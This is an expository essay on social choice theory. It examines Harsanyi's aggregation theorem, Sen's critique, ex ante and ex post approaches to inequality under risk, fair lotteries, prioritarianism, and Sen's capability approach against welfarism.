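Arrow had raised Sen's doubt in 1951, before Harsanyi published either argument. Broome quotes Arrow's observation that we could replace a person's V-values with their squares and describe the same behaviour as maximising the expected square root of the new numbers. The original scale is convenient for describing gambles, but Arrow saw no reason to think it was the right scale for ethics. If we used it for ethics, he wrote, people's tastes for gambling would govern the distribution of income.

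Broome thinks the double meaning of "utility" in economics misled Harsanyi. V-values are numbers that represent preferences, but Harsanyi defended using them in ethics by saying that a von Neumann–Morgenstern utility function is a utility function, "as its name shows", and that its main purpose is to indicate how much importance people attach to their various goals. Broome objects that von Neumann and Morgenstern defined these functions to represent preferences under risk, and that the name doesn't change what the functions mean.

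The assumption that V-values measure a person's good is much older than Harsanyi. Broome calls it Bernoulli's Hypothesis, after the eighteenth-century mathematician Daniel Bernoulli. It implies that risk to a person's good is neither good nor bad in itself. Suppose the goodness of someone's day is the number of hours they spend thinking about philosophy. On Bernoulli's Hypothesis, one such hour for certain is exactly as good as an even chance of two hours or none. Many people would prefer the certain hour, and nothing in the axioms makes that irrational. Their V-values would then be a curved function of the goodness of their days.

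Weymark, who surveyed the debate in 1991 and largely sided with Sen, made a criticism that does not depend on any idea of welfare. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), in *The Utilitarian Relevance of the Aggregation Theorem*, explain that the axioms concern only the order of a person's preferences, so any set of numbers that preserves this order represents them equally well. If we replace each V-value with its square, an observer who added V-values becomes one who adds square roots, though the observer's preferences are the same. Weymark concluded that the difference between a linear and a curved formula has no meaning. This undermines Harsanyi's claim to have derived utilitarianism, but it is also a problem for his critics, who can't call the Sunday speaker averse to inequality unless they have a welfare scale on which the formula curves.

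Even with a complete and objective welfare scale, the theorem does not imply that social welfare must be the sum of individual welfare. Blackorby, Donaldson and Weymark (1980), in *On John Harsanyi's Defences of Utilitarianism*, examined this theorem, Harsanyi's impartial observer argument and his separability argument. Each led to a sum of g(welfare), where g can be any increasing function. They could make g a straight line only by assuming that the zero and the unit of the welfare scale are arbitrary, and they considered this assumption unjustified when better information is available.

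None of this shows that V-values fail to measure welfare. Mongin and Pivato think the fiercest critics are too quick to conclude that V-values don't measure welfare from the fact that they might not, and that the question needs a separate argument.

### Inequality and risk

The theorem restricts inequality-averse functions even if Sen is right about V-values. If Ana cares only about her own welfare, her V-value depends only on that welfare, so a weighted sum of V-values is separable. The Gini-based function is not separable on any welfare scale. Someone who prefers rank weights therefore has to reject one of Harsanyi's assumptions. For this reason, Broome regards the theorem as a strong argument for prioritarianism if we already accept the Pigou–Dalton condition for welfare.

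Harsanyi's theorem also ties society's aversion to inequality to people's aversion to risk. Suppose Ana's and Ben's V-values are the square roots of their welfare. Each is then indifferent between a welfare of 4 for certain and an even chance of 1 and 9. With equal weights, the observer is indifferent between (4, 4) and (1, 9), so 4 is both the equally distributed equivalent of (1, 9) and the certain amount each person would accept in place of the gamble. If Ana and Ben were neutral about risks to their welfare, the observer would have to be neutral about inequality. Broome finds this match surprising, because fairness matters when we weigh one person's interests against another's but has no bearing on a risk that one person takes alone.

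The match is a problem if people have different attitudes to risk. Suppose Ana's V-value is the square root of her welfare, while Ben's V-value is his welfare. With equal weights, the observer scores the profile (1, 9) at 1 + 9 = 10 and the profile (9, 1) at 3 + 1 = 4, and no other weights make the ranking impartial. An observer can satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions and be impartial about welfare only if everyone has the same attitude to risks to their welfare. Broome can avoid the problem because he states the theorem in terms of which lottery is better for a person, and this need not vary with how cautious the person is. Sen and Harsanyi both wrote about preferences, which do vary with caution. Harsanyi could say that V-values are welfare, so that a difference in caution is by definition a difference in how much the outcomes are worth to Ana and Ben, but that is the claim in dispute.

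### A classical utilitarian's lotteries

Fleurbaey and Mongin try to show that the theorem bears on utilitarianism. Sen had objected that it has no independent concept of individual utility that social welfare could be the sum of, so they provide one. They introduce a utilitarian of Bentham's kind, who ranks outcomes without risk by total welfare. They assume that this ranking can be extended to lotteries so that it satisfies the axioms and the utilitarian is indifferent whenever everyone is. Under some technical conditions, they prove that each person's V-values must be a straight-line function of that person's welfare. It follows that any other observer who satisfies Harsanyi's assumptions ranks outcomes by a weighted sum of welfare.

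If, for example, V-values were the square roots of welfare, the aggregation theorem would require the utilitarian to rank outcomes by a weighted sum of square roots. With equal weights, (1, 9) and (4, 4) would tie. But the utilitarian prefers (1, 9), which has the higher total, and no choice of weights makes the two rankings agree everywhere. The general proof starts from the same conflict and shows that it is avoided only if V-values are a straight-line function of welfare.

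Fleurbaey and Mongin know of no utilitarian theorist who would reject the extension to lotteries as irrelevant to utilitarianism, and they think other critics would have to attack the axioms or the Pareto principle directly. But whether the extension exists depends on Ana's and Ben's preferences as well as the utilitarian's principles. If their V-values are straight-line functions of welfare, the utilitarian can add up expected welfare, but if their V-values are square roots of welfare, no extension exists. Given the technical conditions, the assumption that the extension exists is therefore true exactly when V-values measure welfare. Sen can say he doubts this assumption for the same reason he doubts the conclusion.

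The result may be more troubling for classical utilitarians. Suppose again that V-values are the square roots of welfare. One policy gives Ana and Ben an even chance of 1 each or 9 each, and another gives them 4.5 each for certain. Both prefer the certain policy, because it gives each of them a V-value of about 2.12, while the gamble has an expected V-value of 2. A utilitarian who maximises expected total welfare chooses the gamble, since its expected total is 10 rather than 9. If people are averse to risks to their welfare, this utilitarian has to override preferences that everyone shares. Someone who adds up square roots of welfare chooses the certain policy, as Ana and Ben do.

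### Does welfare have a scale of its own?

Greaves defends Harsanyi by denying that Sen's question has a definite answer. She argues that before the theory of choice under risk, the meaning of "well-being" determined which lives were better than others, and perhaps roughly how much better, but not an exact scale. She compares Sen's question to asking whether a cubic package that is "twice as big" needs a doorway twice as wide. It does if "twice as big" means twice the side length, but not if it means twice the face area or volume, and ordinary usage leaves open which is meant. On her view, Harsanyi was therefore entitled to make "well-being" more precise by tying it to V-values. The theorem shows that, on this meaning, a weighted sum of well-being is correct if his assumptions are. Greaves concedes that he has not justified equal weights.

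If this is right, Fleurbaey and Mongin's classical utilitarian has no definite welfare numbers to add up, and Greaves criticises them for writing a symbol for something that nobody has specified. She also considers three ways Sen's side might specify a scale without using lotteries. The first is to count the distinguishable steps of happiness between two states of mind. The second is to use whatever physical quantity in the brain turns out to determine happiness, such as the firing rate of certain neurons. The third is to find parts of a life that contribute to its value independently of one another, and measure each part by its contribution. She doubts that the first two would reflect how much a change matters to a person. V-values do at least reflect this when outcomes are uncertain. Her example of the third divides a life into health, education, housing and so on, and she does not think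 these contribute independently.

Time may be a better candidate. In Broome's example, each hour of philosophy adds the same amount to a day, so we can measure the day by counting hours and then ask whether one hour for certain is as good as an even chance of two hours or none. This question seems to make sense, and anyone who prefers the certain hour has a scale on which V-values curve. But the scale works only if each hour adds the same amount, and in real days and lives the value of an hour often depends on what came before it. Greaves therefore seems right that nobody has yet produced a complete rival to V-values. It is harder to say whether ordinary judgements about the size of gains are definite enough to count against V-values without one.

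Broome gives Harsanyi a better argument than the one from the name "utility". "A greater quantity of wellbeing" plausibly means one that counts for more when we weigh quantities against each other. V-values determine how much gains and losses count within one person's gambles and, by the theorem, between people, so they are a natural measure of wellbeing. If we adopt this measure, nobody can satisfy Harsanyi's assumptions and still give priority to the worse off, because the weight that prioritarians put on Ana's gains is already part of the size of her gains. Broome concludes that the theorem turns the dispute between utilitarians and prioritarians into one about how to measure wellbeing, and that prioritarians need to explain their scale.

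Under Harsanyi's assumptions, the Sunday speaker is a utilitarian if welfare has no scale apart from choices under risk and a prioritarian if it has one, but recommends x either way. Harsanyi's use of "utilitarian" therefore supports utilitarianism less than it seems to, because it covers any ranking that satisfies his assumptions, including one that strongly favours people whom Sen would call badly off. Sen thought that an axiomatic defence of utilitarianism would have more content if its assumptions were further from its conclusion.

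Someone who believes that welfare has its own scale, and wants society to be more averse to inequality than people are to risk, has to give up one of Harsanyi's assumptions. Sen doubted the axioms for society. He thought that a social choice might depend on how fairly a process treats people as well as on its outcomes, an objection that the economist Peter Diamond had raised against the independence axiom in 1967. But *Utilitarianism with and without expected utility* makes an argument like Harsanyi's without any of these axioms, deriving from three weaker ones that comparisons of individual welfare completely determine comparisons of social welfare.

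## When outcomes are uncertain, should chances or results be equal?

Diamond's objection to Harsanyi's axioms rests on a single example. Diamond (1967), in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparison of Utility*, supposed that a government has one indivisible good to give to one of two people. Say that Ana and Ben have equal claims to a donated kidney. Whoever gets it will have a utility of 1, and the other will have 0. The government can give the kidney to Ana outright or toss a coin. Harsanyi's axioms make the two policies equally good:

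1. Ana and Ben have equal claims, so (1, 0) is as good as (0, 1).
2. By independence, a coin toss between two equally good outcomes is exactly as good as either of them.
3. The toss is therefore as good as giving the kidney to Ana.

Diamond thought the toss was better because it gives Ben a "fair shake". A judge took a similar view at the trial of Holmes, a seaman who helped put passengers out of an overloaded longboat after a ship sank in 1841. The judge held that drawing lots would have been the fairest way to choose the victims. He added that a lottery guards against partiality and oppression, which is a reason to use one even if equal chances have no value in themselves.

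The example is a problem for other sums besides the utilitarian one. Adding square roots also gives 1 for both (1, 0) and (0, 1), so a planner who judges only results will again see no reason to toss the coin. Anyone who cares about inequality has to decide whether they care about unequal chances or unequal results.

### Before and after the coin lands

An ex ante function first works out each person's expected utility and then applies the inequality-averse function to these expectations. An ex post function applies it to the results in each possible case and then takes the expected value. For two people and a concave g,

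ex ante: W = g(expected u₁) + g(expected u₂)

ex post: W = expected value of [g(u₁) + g(u₂)].

In Diamond's example, the toss gives Ana and Ben an expected utility of 0.5 each. The ex ante approach adds the square roots of their expected utilities, which gives 1.41 for the toss and 1 for the outright gift. The ex post approach adds the square roots of the utilities they end up with, which gives 1 for both options.

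The expected utilitarian sum is the same whether averaging over possible outcomes comes before or after adding across people, because the expected value of a sum is the sum of the expected values. Other standards can give very different results depending on the order. *Fair Division of Lotteries* (2026) gives an example in which one allocation leaves nobody envying another person's share when shares are valued by their averages, but has only a 1 per cent chance of being free of envy once the outcome is known. Another allocation causes envy when shares are valued by their averages, but has a 99 per cent chance of being free of envy afterwards.

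Suppose Ana and Ben care only about their own expected utility. They can have utilities of (4, 4) for certain or let a coin decide between (1, 9) and (9, 1). The toss gives each of them an expected 5, so both prefer it. A planner who adds the logarithms of their expected utilities (ex ante) agrees. A planner who adds the logarithms of their final utilities (ex post) chooses (4, 4), because (1, 9) and (9, 1) are each only as good as 3 for everyone. The ex post approach therefore violates the Pareto principle for lotteries.

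The ex ante planner violates dominance, the requirement that an option is better if its result is better however the uncertainty turns out. When comparing results alone, this planner also ranks (4, 4) above both (1, 9) and (9, 1), yet prefers a toss between those two to a certain (4, 4). No choice of function avoids the dilemma. If a rule ranks (4, 4) above both unequal profiles, dominance requires it to choose (4, 4), but the Pareto principle for lotteries requires it to choose the toss.

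In *Assessing risky social situations* (2009, journal version 2010), Fleurbaey uses climate change to illustrate the fault in the ex ante approach. In one scenario people near the poles gain and people near the equator suffer, and in the other the reverse happens. In both scenarios the final distribution is much worse than it would be without climate change. But if nobody's expected utility falls, because everyone might gain, an ex ante egalitarian has to call the change harmless.

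The same choice arises in planning public services. *Ex-ante versus Ex-post* (2026) compares judging a facility's location by the highest expected cost anyone faces with judging it by the expected value of the highest cost. Suppose Ana and Ben live at opposite ends of a street one kilometre long, and a coin toss decides which end gets a clinic. Each has an expected trip of half a kilometre, the same as if the clinic were in the middle, but after the toss one of them always has to travel the full kilometre.

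### A quadratic function for fair chances

Epstein and Segal (1992), in *Quadratic Social Welfare Functions*, turned Diamond's judgement into a theory. They keep Harsanyi's assumptions about individuals, as well as the Pareto principle and continuity, but replace independence for society with two weaker requirements:

- Randomisation preference: if two lotteries are equally good for society, but one person prefers the first and another prefers the second, an even chance of either is better than both.
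- Mixture symmetry: if two lotteries are equally good for society, a mixture with odds of one third to two thirds is as good as the mixture with those odds reversed. The same goes for any other odds.

They prove that the social ranking must then follow a quadratic function of people's expected V-values. As the odds shift from one lottery to another, the function's value traces a parabola. If the parabola's two ends are at the same height, it is symmetrical about the middle, so reversing the odds changes nothing. If it also bends downwards, fifty-fifty odds are best.

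Their main example, for two people with positive utilities, is

W = A(u₁² + u₂²) + 2u₁u₂,

where u₁ and u₂ are expected utilities and A is at least 0 and less than 1. As A approaches 1 the function approaches (u₁ + u₂)², which ranks options as the utilitarian sum does. At A = 0 it ranks them as the sum of logarithms does. At A = 0.5, giving Ana the kidney scores 0.5 and the toss scores 0.75.

This function can also be written as the square of the mean minus a multiple of the variance, so it is close to the theory of average and dispersion that Harsanyi attributed to Sen. But whereas the mean minus the variance can fall when one person gains, W always rises if Ben's utility rises and Ana's stays the same. Like the power family, the function requires utilities to have a common unit and a meaningful zero. It also violates dominance because it ranks the toss above both of its possible results,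 as any theory that follows Diamond this closely must.

### After the coin has landed

Suppose the coin has landed in Ana's favour. If the planner considers the matter afresh, the choice is again between giving her the kidney and tossing a coin. Diamond's reasoning implies that another toss is better, and the same holds after every toss, so the planner could go on tossing for ever.

Epstein and Segal reply that the planner should remember the first toss. Ben has had his chance, so he and Ana no longer have equal claims. In their example, a planner has one indivisible unit of health and two units of money to allocate, and ranks policies by the product of expected utilities. Health is worth 10 to whoever gets it, one unit of money is worth 2, and two units are worth 3. The best plan is to toss a coin for the health and give each person one unit of money, so that each has an expected utility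 of 7 and the product is 49.

After Ana wins, her utility is 12 and Ben's is 2, so the product is 24. Giving Ben both units of money would change their utilities to 10 and 3 and raise the product to 30, so a planner who looks only at the present situation takes Ana's money. If Ana and Ben had known this in advance, each would have expected a utility of only 6.5, rather than 7. Epstein and Segal's planner instead adds to each person's utility what that person would have had if the coin had landed the other way. The original plan then scores (12 + 2) × (2 + 12) = 196 and the change scores (10 + 2) × (3 + 12) = 180, so the planner keeps to the plan.

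This makes the ex ante approach consistent, but it implies that Ben should accept 2 while Ana has 12 because he might have been in her place. It also raises the question of how far back to look. Harsanyi asked why a "bureaucratic lottery" should be fairer than the biological lottery that distributes talents and health. Epstein and Segal agree that nature's lottery can be enough, and see it as an advantage that their theory does not recommend reshuffling people's genes or making healthy people exchange organs with unlucky people. They leave open when the planner should start counting chances.

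A planner who cares about equal chances rather than equal results may give Sen's disabled person less income than others. Suppose the planner compares plans before birth, when Ana and Ben have the same chance of the disability that halves the utility a person gets from income. Each has an expected utility of 11.2 if the disabled person gets 20 of the 100 units of income and the other gets 80, compared with 10.6 if incomes are equal and 8.9 if utilities are equal. Since Ana and Ben have the same chances under every plan, even a very inequality-averse ex ante function chooses the plan with the highest expected utility, which is the utilitarian division Sen objected to. *What is the general Welfare?* (2025) makes a related point about Harsanyi's impartial observer, whose equal chance of occupying every position does not prevent extreme inequality afterwards.

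In the experiments in *When Fair Isn't Fair*, some subjects first chose allocations that equalised chances and later switched to ones that equalised results. Roughly 40 per cent of subjects strictly preferred to commit in advance, and about 30 per cent preferred to keep their options open. Subjects who tended to switch were disproportionately likely to want their options open, so they do not seem to have regarded the later judgement as a lapse to guard against.

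### Counting unfairness as part of the outcome

Broome had proposed a way to keep both Diamond's judgement and the axioms. If Ana gets the kidney without a toss, Ben goes without it and is also treated unfairly. If she gets it after a toss, he only goes without it. The profile (1, 0) leaves out this difference. Suppose we count the unfairness as a loss of 0.2 to Ben. The outright gift then gives (1, −0.2) and the toss gives (1, 0) or (0, 1), so the toss is better even by the utilitarian sum, 1 to 0.8. This also solves the problem of endless tossing, because a second toss would not remove any unfairness.

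Broome's *Selecting people randomly* (1984) argues that a utilitarian approach is inadequate for deciding when fairness requires a lottery, so the proposal does not reduce fairness to ordinary welfare. Fleurbaey accepts the proposal for his own theory because having had a chance is a fact about a person's own life. He does not want to treat inequality the same way, since it is a fact about how one person's life compares with another's.

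*Fairness and risk attitudes* accepts that Diamond's insight calls for a careful description of outcomes, but doubts that it settles how to describe them or whether they can be described without contradiction. The von Neumann–Morgenstern axioms cover every lottery over the outcomes, including a contradictory one that gives "Ana gets the kidney after a fair toss" for certain, with no toss. The axioms also risk becoming empty, because no judgement can break them if we may add an unfairness to the outcomes whenever one appears to. Broome's reply is persuasive only when we have independent reason to think that a person has suffered unfairness, as Ben seems to have when the government passes him over without a reason.

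Eyal's *Against Fair Chances* argues, against both Diamond and Broome, that fairness does not apply directly to chances and that equalising them has no value in itself. On this view, a coin toss may still help prevent favouritism, as the judge in the longboat case thought.

### Shared luck and opposite luck

Another weakness of the expected logarithmic sum is that it does not depend on how Ana's and Ben's fortunes are connected. In the original toss, one of them ends at 9 and the other at 1. Suppose instead that they share the same luck, so that both end at 9 or both end at 1. Each person faces the same prospect as before, so the ex post sum of logarithms gives the two cases the same score, even though only the original toss leads to great inequality.

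Fleurbaey proposes finding the equally distributed equivalent of the results in each case, then taking the expected value of these equivalents. The table applies this method to the logarithm and gives each score as the utility that would be equally good if everyone had it for certain.

| Prospect | Ex ante | Ex post | Fleurbaey's rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| (4, 4) for certain | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| One person gets 9 and the other 1 | 5 | 3 | 3 |
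| Each tosses a separate coin for 9 or 1 | 5 | 3 | 4 |
| Both get 9 or both get 1 | 5 | 3 | 5 |

When Ana and Ben share the same luck, the ex post sum ranks 4 each for certain above a gamble that both of them prefer and that cannot create inequality. It does so only because the curve meant to express concern for equality also makes the planner more cautious than they are. Fleurbaey's rule ranks the gamble higher.

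He derives the rule from dominance and two limited versions of the Pareto principle. One covers choices without risk. The other requires the planner to respect people's expected utilities when everyone is certain to end up equal, whatever happens. The argument is short:

1. The results (1, 9) and (9, 1) are each as good as (3, 3). By dominance, replacing them with (3, 3) leaves the value of the prospect unchanged.
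2. We can replace the results in any prospect in this way, so that everybody has the same utility in each case.
3. Everyone then faces the same risk, so the planner must rank prospects by the expected utility that they all share.

The rule still rejects the original toss, which Ana and Ben both want. Fleurbaey defends this by asking what they would want if they knew how the coin would land. One of them would then prefer (4, 4), and welfare economists normally put informed preferences ahead of uninformed ones. An impartial planner already knows everything relevant about the final distribution, because it doesn't matter who gets which result. If Ana and Ben won or lost together, the planner would not know the final distribution. The defence seems stronger when a government imposes a risk than when two adults agree to one. Fleurbaey argues that people who choose a risk may be responsible for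 their attitude to risk, but not for their luck.

The rule has a disputable consequence for public safety. Suppose 9 stands for surviving and 1 for dying early, and three hazards each cause one expected death between Ana and Ben. Under the rule, the planner should work hardest to prevent the hazard that is sure to kill exactly one of them, then the one that threatens them independently, and last the one that kills both or neither. Many people, however, think a catastrophe that kills everyone is especially bad. Fleurbaey suggests that this intuition comes from concern for future generations, whom the example leaves out.

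A more serious problem is that Fleurbaey's rule violates separability. Its ranking of two options can depend on the utility of someone the choice doesn't affect, even someone who died long ago. Let g be the square root, and suppose that Ana can have a utility of 4.5 for certain or an even chance of 1 or 9, while Ben's utility is the same whatever she does. If Ben's utility is 0, the rule ranks the gamble higher, by 1.25 to 1.13. If it is 9, the rule ranks the certain option higher, by 6.56 to 6.5.

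We might try to repair this by requiring the planner to respect any group whose members share a risk, as long as the risk leaves everybody else unaffected. Fleurbaey shows that this is impossible for anyone who is averse to inequality and accepts dominance. Using logarithms, compare three prospects:

- **P:** Ana and Ben have 2 each for certain.
- **Q:** Ben has 2, and Ana has an even chance of 4.1 and 0.1.
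- **R:** Ana and Ben have an even chance of 2.9 each and 0.9 each.

Suppose option P gives Ana and another person 2 each for certain. Q also gives the other person 2, but Ana gets 4.1 if a coin lands heads and 0.1 if it lands tails. R gives both people 2.9 on heads and 0.9 on tails. Q is better than P, because only Ana is affected and she expects 2.1. P is better than R, because both people share the risk in R and expect 1.9. So Q must be better than R. But if we are averse to inequality, (2.9, 2.9) is better than (4.1, 2) on heads, and (0.9, 0.9) is better than (0.1, 2) on tails. By dominance, R is then at least as good as Q. Only a weighted sum of expected utilities avoids this contradiction, and this result needs much weaker assumptions than Harsanyi's theorem.

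Fleurbaey calls this dependence on past generations a serious challenge to inequality aversion in general. He answers that it may be reasonable, since the rule then discourages risks that could leave our descendants worse off than our ancestors, much as principles of sustainability do. *Inequality aversion and separability in social risk evaluation* (2013) offers a more limited solution. If the planner may ignore only the utility levels of the dead, the function must be utilitarian or take a special multiplicative form. The multiplicative form allows any degree of inequality aversion, but only if people's utilities stay within a certain range.

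Rank weights have an advantage when a risk cannot change who is worse off. If Ana is worse off than Ben in every outcome, the Gini-based function gives each of them a fixed weight, so it adds no risk aversion to their own. Fleurbaey proves that the rank-weighted functions are the only continuous and impartial ones that satisfy dominance and respect expected utilities whenever a risk cannot change people's order.

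### One person's risk and two people's shares

The legal scholar Matthew Adler defends the ex post approach that Fleurbaey criticises. *Inequality and Uncertainty* (2006), which he wrote with Chris Sanchirico, links that approach to the sure-thing principle, under which we compare two options by ignoring any case in which they have the same result. In one example, two people either receive (3, 1) for certain or face a coin toss between (4, 0) and (0, 4). The toss gives each person an expected 2, but both possible results are more unequal than (3, 1). Adler and Sanchirico conclude that "policymakers should focus on the prospects for equity, not the equity of prospects". Mongin and Pivato explain that the ex post approach typically favours spending more on preventing pandemics, terrorist attacks and natural disasters, which expose everyone to a small risk but hurt a few people very badly.

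Adler, Bossert and colleagues (2025) have since worked out the axioms that lead to ex post prioritarianism and to ex post sufficientarianism, which gives priority to people who do not have enough. They also compare how well the two satisfy particular versions of the Pareto principle for lotteries.

The philosophers Michael Otsuka and Alex Voorhoeve think that prioritarians go wrong even when only one person is involved. Suppose Ana can have 4 for certain or an even chance of 1 and 9. It seems reasonable for someone acting on her behalf to choose the gamble, which gives her an expected 5. If we must instead choose between giving Ana and Ben 4 each and giving Ana 1 and Ben 9, the larger total seems much less decisive, because Ben's gain does not make up for Ana's loss. An ex post prioritarian who adds logarithms prefers the 4s in both cases, and so refuses the gamble on Ana's behalf. In *Equality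 versus Priority*, Otsuka and Voorhoeve argue that egalitarian views better respect both the unity of one person's life and the separateness of different people. Fleurbaey's rule draws the distinction they want, because it values Ana's gamble at 5, which is better than a certain 4, and the unequal result for two people at 3, which is worse than 4 each.

*Prioritarianism* defends a pluralist version of the view. It agrees that the two cases differ but attributes the difference to autonomy. What Ana would choose matters when only she is affected, and a prioritarian can value her autonomy as well as her welfare. Otsuka and Voorhoeve can avoid this answer by assuming that we know nothing about Ana's own attitudes. The paper replies that they must then hold that welfare consists in an objective list of goods and that only a narrow range of attitudes to risk is rational. This defence works for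 pluralists, but someone who cares only about the priority-weighted sum still has to explain why Ana should not have her gamble.

Perhaps both chances and results matter. Voorhoeve and Fleurbaey, in *Priority or Equality for Possible People?*, consider choices that affect who will exist, and argue that we should distribute a combination of people's final and expected well-being in an egalitarian way. In the original toss, if expected utility counts for half, the winner's 9 and the loser's 1 become 7 and 3. For a planner who adds logarithms, that is as good as 4.6 each, so the toss is better than (4, 4). If expected utility counts for a quarter, they become 8 and 2, and the toss is exactly as good as (4, 4). If it counts for less, the planner overrides Ana and Ben's preference for the toss.

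## Did Sen think that a better function of utilities would be enough?

All the functions so far, whether planners apply them to chances or to results, rank outcomes by utilities alone. Gilardone traces how Sen moved from seeking a better function of this kind in 1974, as a compromise between Bentham and Rawls, to blaming welfarism itself in the late 1970s. In his 1979 lecture, Sen argued that the utilitarian sum, equality of total utility and Rawls's theory all fail to give an adequate account of equality, even in combination.

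### Equal utilities and leximin

Equalising people's total utility, the obvious alternative to the utilitarian sum, identifies the ideal case but doesn't rank two unequal profiles. Sen shows that a natural way of completing the ranking leads to leximin, which ignores both the size of losses and the number of people who lose. Leximin ranks (3, 2) above both (10, 1) and (4, 1), although moving to (3, 2) takes 7 from the better-off person in the first case and 1 in the second.

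Sen considered limiting leximin's priority for the worse-off to conflicts between exactly two people. He found that, given the usual conditions on rankings, this limited rule implies full leximin, because changes that each affect only two people can add up to one that affects everyone.

A less extreme function, such as the sum of the square roots of utilities, avoids both faults. It ranks (10, 1) above (3, 2) and (3, 2) above (4, 1). But Sen's further objection applies to every mixture of the sum and leximin, because they all ignore everything about an outcome except people's utilities.

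Sen took one example from Rawls. Suppose Ben enjoys seeing Ana have less liberty than he does. A function of utilities counts this pleasure the same as an equal pleasure from food or music. Inequality aversion doesn't help, because it responds only to who is worse off. If Ben is worse off, his pleasure gets extra weight. Rawls thought such pleasures wrong in themselves, but Sen pointed out that to reject welfarism, it is enough to think they should count for somewhat less than other pleasures.

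Another example is equal pay for equal work. A woman can demand the same wage as her male coworkers because she does the same job, without claiming that lower pay would leave her with less well-being than they have.

### Primary goods

Rawls's theory avoids some of these problems because it compares people's shares of primary goods. It does not give extra income to people who, in Sen's example, need champagne and caviar to be as content as others are with a sandwich and beer. But it gives a disabled person no extra income for the disability either. Rawls said that hard cases can "distract our moral perception". Sen replied that leaving them out guarantees a mistake, and that even apart from hard cases, people differ in health, climate, working conditions and body size. Gilardone notes that Sen softened this criticism when he reprinted the lecture in 1982, accepting that Rawls meant to postpone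 hard cases rather than ignore them.

Sen called the focus on goods a kind of "fetishism", because goods matter for what they do for people. In *The Standard of Living*, Sen (1985) gives the example of two poor people, one of whom has more money and eats more. If that person also has a faster metabolism and a parasitic disease, he may be more undernourished than the other, and it would be odd to say that he has the higher standard of living.

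### What people are able to do and be

Sen proposed judging people's advantages by their capabilities. In his terms, a functioning is a living condition, such as being well nourished, and a capability is the ability to achieve it. The basic capabilities in his 1979 lecture include being able to move about, meet one's nutritional needs, have clothes and shelter, and take part in community life. The goods that a capability requires vary between people and societies. Adam Smith had observed, for example, that the clothes a person needs to appear in public without shame depend on local custom.

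The main argument for capabilities over utilities is that people adapt to deprivation. Someone who is poor, overworked and ill may be satisfied because religion, propaganda or custom has taught them to be. Desires adapt too. Sen writes that the "hopeless destitute" and the "tamed housewife" may "have the courage to desire little", so fulfilling their desires is no great success. He thinks we can compare the strength of different people's desires, but that the comparison gives a distorted picture of how well they live.

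In the disability example, Ana and Ben had 100 units of income to divide between them, and an income of y gave Ana a utility of √y and Ben 2√y. To include adaptation, suppose that Ana's cheerful temperament adds 7.1 to her utility at every income. With 50 units each, they are now about equally happy, but Ana still can't move about, and an extra unit of income still adds less to her utility than to Ben's.

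| Rule | Ana's income, original example | Ana's income, cheerful Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Sum of utilities | 20 | 20 |
| Sum of square roots of utilities | 39 | 26 |
| Maximin | 80 | 50 |

The inequality-averse rules now give Ana less, although her disability is the same. The more averse a rule is to inequality of utility, the more her cheerfulness reduces her share. If her temperament added 12 instead of 7.1, maximin would give her about 26 and Ben 74.

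Suppose we instead use √y and 2√y to measure what Ana and Ben are able to do. The original column then applies whether or not Ana is cheerful, but maximizing the sum still gives her only 20. Sen notes that planners can use an index of capabilities in many ways, including adding it up or applying leximin to it. Anyone who measures capabilities therefore still has to decide how averse to be to inequality in them.

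The example doesn't show how common adaptation is, or when contentment is a sign of it. LibreTexts' *The capability approach and adaptive preferences* cites the philosopher Serene Khader, who argues that not all supposed cases fit the standard account of adaptation. A woman who accepts a bad bargain because every alternative is worse may know that she would like more, so it would be a mistake to treat her choice as a symptom of conditioning.

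Welfarists can also reply that Ana's utility includes more than her mood. Blackorby and Bossert (2004), in *Interpersonal comparisons of well-being*, hold that liberty and autonomy are valuable because they contribute to well-being, so a welfarist needs a comprehensive notion of it. By that standard, a cheerful person who cannot leave the house may be badly off, in which case an inequality-averse function will give her priority. This seems a good answer to the adaptation argument, but welfarists who give it accept Sen's point that happiness and desire are poor measures of well-being. Sen saw little reason to stretch the idea of happiness to cover things like liberty and autonomy when we can value them directly. The broader notion also doesn't settle the case of equal pay, where the complaint isn't about anyone's level of well-being.

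### Choosing what is worse for everyone

The strongest argument for welfarism appeals to the Pareto principle. The political theorist Robert Goodin suggested in 1991 that one outcome can be better than another only if it is better for somebody. Blackorby and Bossert warn that without this condition, we may recommend "empty gestures" that help no one and perhaps harm people. Goodin's condition implies that two outcomes are equally good if everyone has the same utility in both. Welfarism follows if the ranking must also cover every possible set of utilities and compare two outcomes using only people's utilities in those two.

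Kaplow and Shavell (2001) argue for the claim in their title, *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle*. Their argument can be illustrated with two policies. Ana's utility is the same under both, and so is Ben's. One policy buys Ana a wheelchair, and the other pays for entertainment she enjoys just as much.

1. A planner who values Ana's mobility for its own sake ranks the wheelchair policy higher.
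2. Add a little extra food for both people to the entertainment policy. Ana and Ben now both prefer it.
3. If small changes in the amount of food make only small changes in the planner's evaluation, a small enough addition will not reverse the ranking. The planner still chooses the wheelchair, against the wishes of both.

In their reply to critics, *Any Non-welfarist Method of Policy Assessment Violates the Pareto Principle* (2004), Kaplow and Shavell list capabilities among the targets of their result, along with principles such as making the punishment fit the crime.

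The legal scholar Howard Chang had already answered earlier versions of the argument in *The Possibility of a Fair Paretian* (2000), which describes two ways of caring about more than utilities without opposing a unanimous preference. One of them is to use fairness only to break ties, so that the wheelchair is chosen unless Ana and Ben gain anything at all from the alternative. This rule violates the assumption in the third step, but Woo (2018), in *Kaplow–Shavell welfarism without continuity*, proves the result from the weaker assumption that a ranking should not magnify small errors.

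Chang's other way is to let facts about fairness determine how the function trades one person's utility against another's. For example, we could count Ana's utility four times because she is disabled. The function 4u₁ + u₂ rises whenever one person gains and the other doesn't lose, so it never conflicts with what both want. It gives Ana 80 units of income however cheerful she is, the same amount as rescaling her utility did in the disability example. Kaplow and Shavell concede that their result excludes functions that vary between societies in this way only if one adds further assumptions, which they find compelling. They reply that the fairness principles they criticise are different, because those principles make choices within a single society depend on more than utilities.

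A planner can therefore favour disabled people and still respect unanimous preferences. But the planner can't value a particular ability for its own sake, because the weight of 4 favours whatever Ana enjoys most, whether or not that is a wheelchair.

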